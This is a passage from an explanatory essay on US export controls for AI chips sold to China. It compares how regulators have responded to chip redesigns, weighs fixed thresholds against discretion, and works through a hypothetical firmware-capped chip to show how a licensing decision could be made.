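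|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the chip | H20, 2024 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Move the threshold | Link test dropped, October 2023 | 12 months | A800, H800 | RTX 4090 gaming card |
| Add a second quantity | Performance density, October 2023 | 12 months | Small, efficient chips such as the L4 | Gaming chips, until BIS exempted them |
| Send an individual letter | H20, April 2025 | 18 months | H20, MI308 | RTX 5090D gaming card, apparently |
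| Presume control | Foundry rule, January 2025 | 27 months | Chips with understated ratings | Honest designers without approval |
| Judge by purpose | Data-centre rule, November 2026 | 4 years | Renting controlled chips abroad | Harmless work for Chinese firms |
| Review case by case | H200, January 2026 | 5 weeks | New designs made only for export | Export-only chips weaker than the H200 |

### What each response costs

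Accepting a chip takes no effort, and it makes sense if the chip is poor at the task that worries the regulator. The risk is that the chip will sell in large numbers. NVIDIA shipped about a million H20s in 2024, while BIS was not restricting them.

A new threshold treats every company alike, but it also covers products that nobody was worried about. The RTX 4090 fell outside the 2022 rule only because it has no fast links, so it came under control when BIS dropped the link test. The density limit would have covered more gaming chips as manufacturing improved, so BIS exempted weaker chips not meant for data centres and asked the public how to draw that line more precisely. Fortune (2024) reports that NVIDIA developed its replacement gaming card after having "extensively engaged" with the government. Gamers lost little, but NVIDIA could now also design chips to stay just within the exemption's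 limit.

Some companies wanted more notice before new rules took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. It gave 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 rule, but within a week it told NVIDIA that the limits on its strongest data-centre chips applied immediately.

A letter needs no notice period, so it is fast but hard on the company that receives it. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed that it learned only five days after the H20 notice that the requirement would last indefinitely. NVIDIA first estimated the cost at $5.5 billion, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld). A letter also gives other chipmakers no published figure to design to or check their chips against.

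The foundry presumption suits cases where the regulator can't trust a designer's own figures. It burdens honest newcomers, who have to prove their chips are harmless or wait for approval.

Rules about how a chip is used can apply after it is sold. According to the National Law Review, under the November 2026 rule a controlled chip already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using it for Chinese customers. But companies may not know what such a rule forbids. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to the export rules. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says supplying chips for such services to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

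Case-by-case review lets the regulator consider the buyer and the quantity as well as the chip, but it takes work and can produce odd results. The January 2026 policy effectively excludes chips made only for export, so an H200 is eligible but an export-only chip with a TPP of 5,000 is not. Approval doesn't guarantee a sale, since Beijing was holding up large imports of H200s even before NVIDIA stopped shipping them.

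### Fixed numbers or discretion

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, made the case for discretion at a defence forum in California on 2 December 2023, when she warned that she would control redesigned chips "the very next day". Martin (2023), in *We cannot let China get these chips*, reports that she singled out NVIDIA.

She also admitted that companies had traditionally dealt with export controls by designing products just below the limit. Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023) reports that she wanted government engineers to talk continuously with the companies' engineers. The government could then explain which capabilities it wanted to deny China, instead of only publishing a number.

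NVIDIA answered that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" and working on compliant products. According to Raimondo, Jensen Huang told her privately, "Tell us the rules, we'll work with you." Both replies are arguments for fixed numbers. A chip takes years to develop, and a company can't plan one around a policy aim that officials may reinterpret before the chip goes on sale.

But nine days after her warning, Raimondo said in a Reuters interview carried by Cyprus Mail (2023) that NVIDIA "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, because most would have commercial uses. She ruled out only the most powerful chips, which could train frontier models. The H20 fits her description of a permitted chip fairly well, which may be why she never restricted it.

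The Economist's *Picking losers* called Raimondo's original threat bombastic, since her department had taken a full year to close the previous gap. NVIDIA still sold the H20, L20 and L2 after the threat, and only the next administration restricted the H20. This is weak evidence against discretion in general, though, because Raimondo never used the power she described. The conditions in the January 2026 policy seem to have worked better. No chip designed to fit that policy's numerical limits is publicly known, although a company could easily build one that met them.

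Discretion also gives companies a reason to lobby. The government reversed its H20 decision within about three months. Financial Express reports that the H200 policy followed months of lobbying by Huang, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* links it to his strong personal relationship with President Trump. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the policy on other grounds, saying that controls should evolve with technology. Lobbying can also influence a numerical limit, but a published limit at least applies to every company.

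Rivals negotiating a treaty would find it very hard to agree on broad discretion, because each side would expect the other to use it against its chips. Aarne and Petrie expect states to keep renegotiating the thresholds instead. They note that no technical mechanism could stop a state with its own chip factories from ignoring a new threshold, so each change needs consent. They would also let the size limit on unmonitored clusters rise or fall as evidence about the danger accumulates.

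With this approach, a state that benefits from a gap can refuse to renegotiate. A treaty could reduce that problem by making each threshold revert to a stricter default after, say, two years unless the parties renewed it. A state that wanted to keep the looser threshold would then have to negotiate.

### Whether limits on chips still work

Gupta and colleagues argue in "Whack-a-Chip" that hardware limits are futile because Chinese companies can use better software to train leading models on permitted chips. Aarne and Petrie say that smuggling replaced legal circumvention after October 2023.

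The evidence in "Whack-a-Chip" comes from Tencent's documents and code, not from tests on chips. Gupta and colleagues searched Hunyuan-Large's training code for features that would rule out some processors. The code uses a communication library that runs only on NVIDIA GPUs and a 16-bit format that NVIDIA has supported only since 2020. It also turns on direct transfers between servers, a feature NVIDIA limits to data-centre products. That leaves a few families of GPU, including the A100, H100 and H20, and nothing in the code shows which one Tencent used. We therefore depend on Tencent's statement that it was the H20, which there is no particular reason to doubt.

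To show how far software can compensate, Gupta and colleagues collect results from other work:

- Training partly at 16 bits can be up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100 as training entirely at 32 bits.
- An A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, four times its 32-bit matrix speed.
- Storing an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 8 bits instead of 16 changes its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by only about 0.02%.

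These gains are real, but an H100 owner gets them too, so they don't narrow the gap between an H100 and an H20.

The argument is stronger when it concerns absolute capability. Gupta and colleagues report that Hunyuan-Large matched or beat leading open models on several benchmarks, including some of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 17 times as much computing as training Hunyuan-Large did. A fixed limit on chips will eventually fail to keep a particular capability out of reach, because efficiency gains like this reduce the computing needed to achieve it.

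Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances make the largest training runs more productive, so developers with more compute should stay ahead. Those developers can then use their better models to build defences against weaker models. This is a good answer if the aim is to preserve a lead, but it is less convincing for a danger that has no good defence, because having a better model then helps little.

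Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the limits were an obstacle. A study described by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, these developers went to some trouble to get banned chips while permitted ones were available. Tencent's president said the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). By comparison, NVIDIA's last reported quarter of licensed Hopper sales to China was $2.4 billion, or about $10 billion a year. The forecast is only one bank's estimate, and NVIDIA expects other customers to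 buy the chips instead.

The same evidence counts against the claim that smuggling had replaced legal circumvention. Chinese companies bought NVIDIA's later redesigns and also rented computing capacity abroad, apparently lawfully. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, and that many of their data centres rented capacity to Chinese customers. If BIS is right that the 2023 rule already covered this, some of these rentals were illegal, but they still weren't smuggling. The fingerprint study can't establish which method a developer used, because patterns in a model don't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented.

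"Futile" therefore seems clearly wrong for training at the frontier, and "replaced" is wrong about how buyers got around the rules. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the US government regularly train models on restricted hardware to find out how capable such models can be, which would help whichever side is right. A regulator could do the same with any new chip that falls just below a limit.

### One decision, worked through

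Suppose a company designs chip Q for sale to China. Its 780 mm² die has a dense speed of 147 TFLOPS at 16 bits, twice that at 8 bits and four times that at 4 bits.

| Quantity | Chip Q | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,352 | 2,400 |
| Performance density | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 1,380 | 1,400 (reported) |
| Interconnect bandwidth, GB/s | 310 | 1,100 (reported) |
| Memory and interconnect together, GB/s | 1,690 | 1,700 (reported) |

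The chip costs $10,000, and a Chinese cloud company has ordered 40,000 of them. The regulator's aim is to limit the training of large models, and it needs to find out four things:

1. **Is the rating true?** An independent laboratory times matrix multiplication in every format and confirms a TPP of 2,352.
2. **What holds it there?** The maker's design documents reveal that signed firmware runs the matrix units at half speed.
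3. **How much is the buyer getting?** Purchase orders, grouped by owner, confirm 40,000 chips, with the arithmetic throughput of about 6,000 H100s.
4. **What is it for?** The buyer says it will serve a chatbot, but it has ordered enough network equipment to connect all the chips in one cluster.

At 35% of peak 16-bit speed, the cluster could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly seven times what it took to train Hunyuan-Large. Using the 4-bit mode might raise that total.

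The deciding fact is that chip Q's cap is set in firmware. Without the cap, the chip would have a TPP of 4,704 and a density of 6.0, which would put it in 3A090.a. Unlocking the whole order would give the buyer as much extra arithmetic capacity as another $400 million of chips, so the buyer would have good reason to make a serious attempt.

The regulator should send the maker a letter requiring a licence for any sale that takes one owner's total above 1,000 chips. Unlocking 1,000 chips is worth at most $10 million, so smaller customers can still buy the chip without a licence. Lowering the TPP threshold to 2,300 would just lead the maker to design a chip rated at 2,299, and a much lower threshold would catch older products. Adding a limit on memory or links wouldn't help, because chip Q is already weak in both. The November 2026 rule wouldn't help either, because it counts only chips that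 are already controlled.

The regulator should withdraw the letter if the maker replaces the firmware cap with permanent fuses and a laboratory confirms that the unrestricted firmware can't override them. The buyer would still get a cluster with the arithmetic throughput of 6,000 H100s, but refusing this one order would achieve little because NVIDIA is thought to have shipped 25 times that much throughput in H20s in 2024. The letter would also serve no purpose if the buyer could get faster Chinese chips in sufficient numbers at a similar price.

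Other findings would call for a stricter response. If a second company released a similar chip, the regulator should publish a general rule on firmware caps, because a letter to one maker doesn't bind its competitors. If test runs showed that chip Q could train large models at 4 bits with no loss of quality, the regulator would need to review even the fused version, and would have reason to give 4-bit arithmetic more weight in the rating of every chip.
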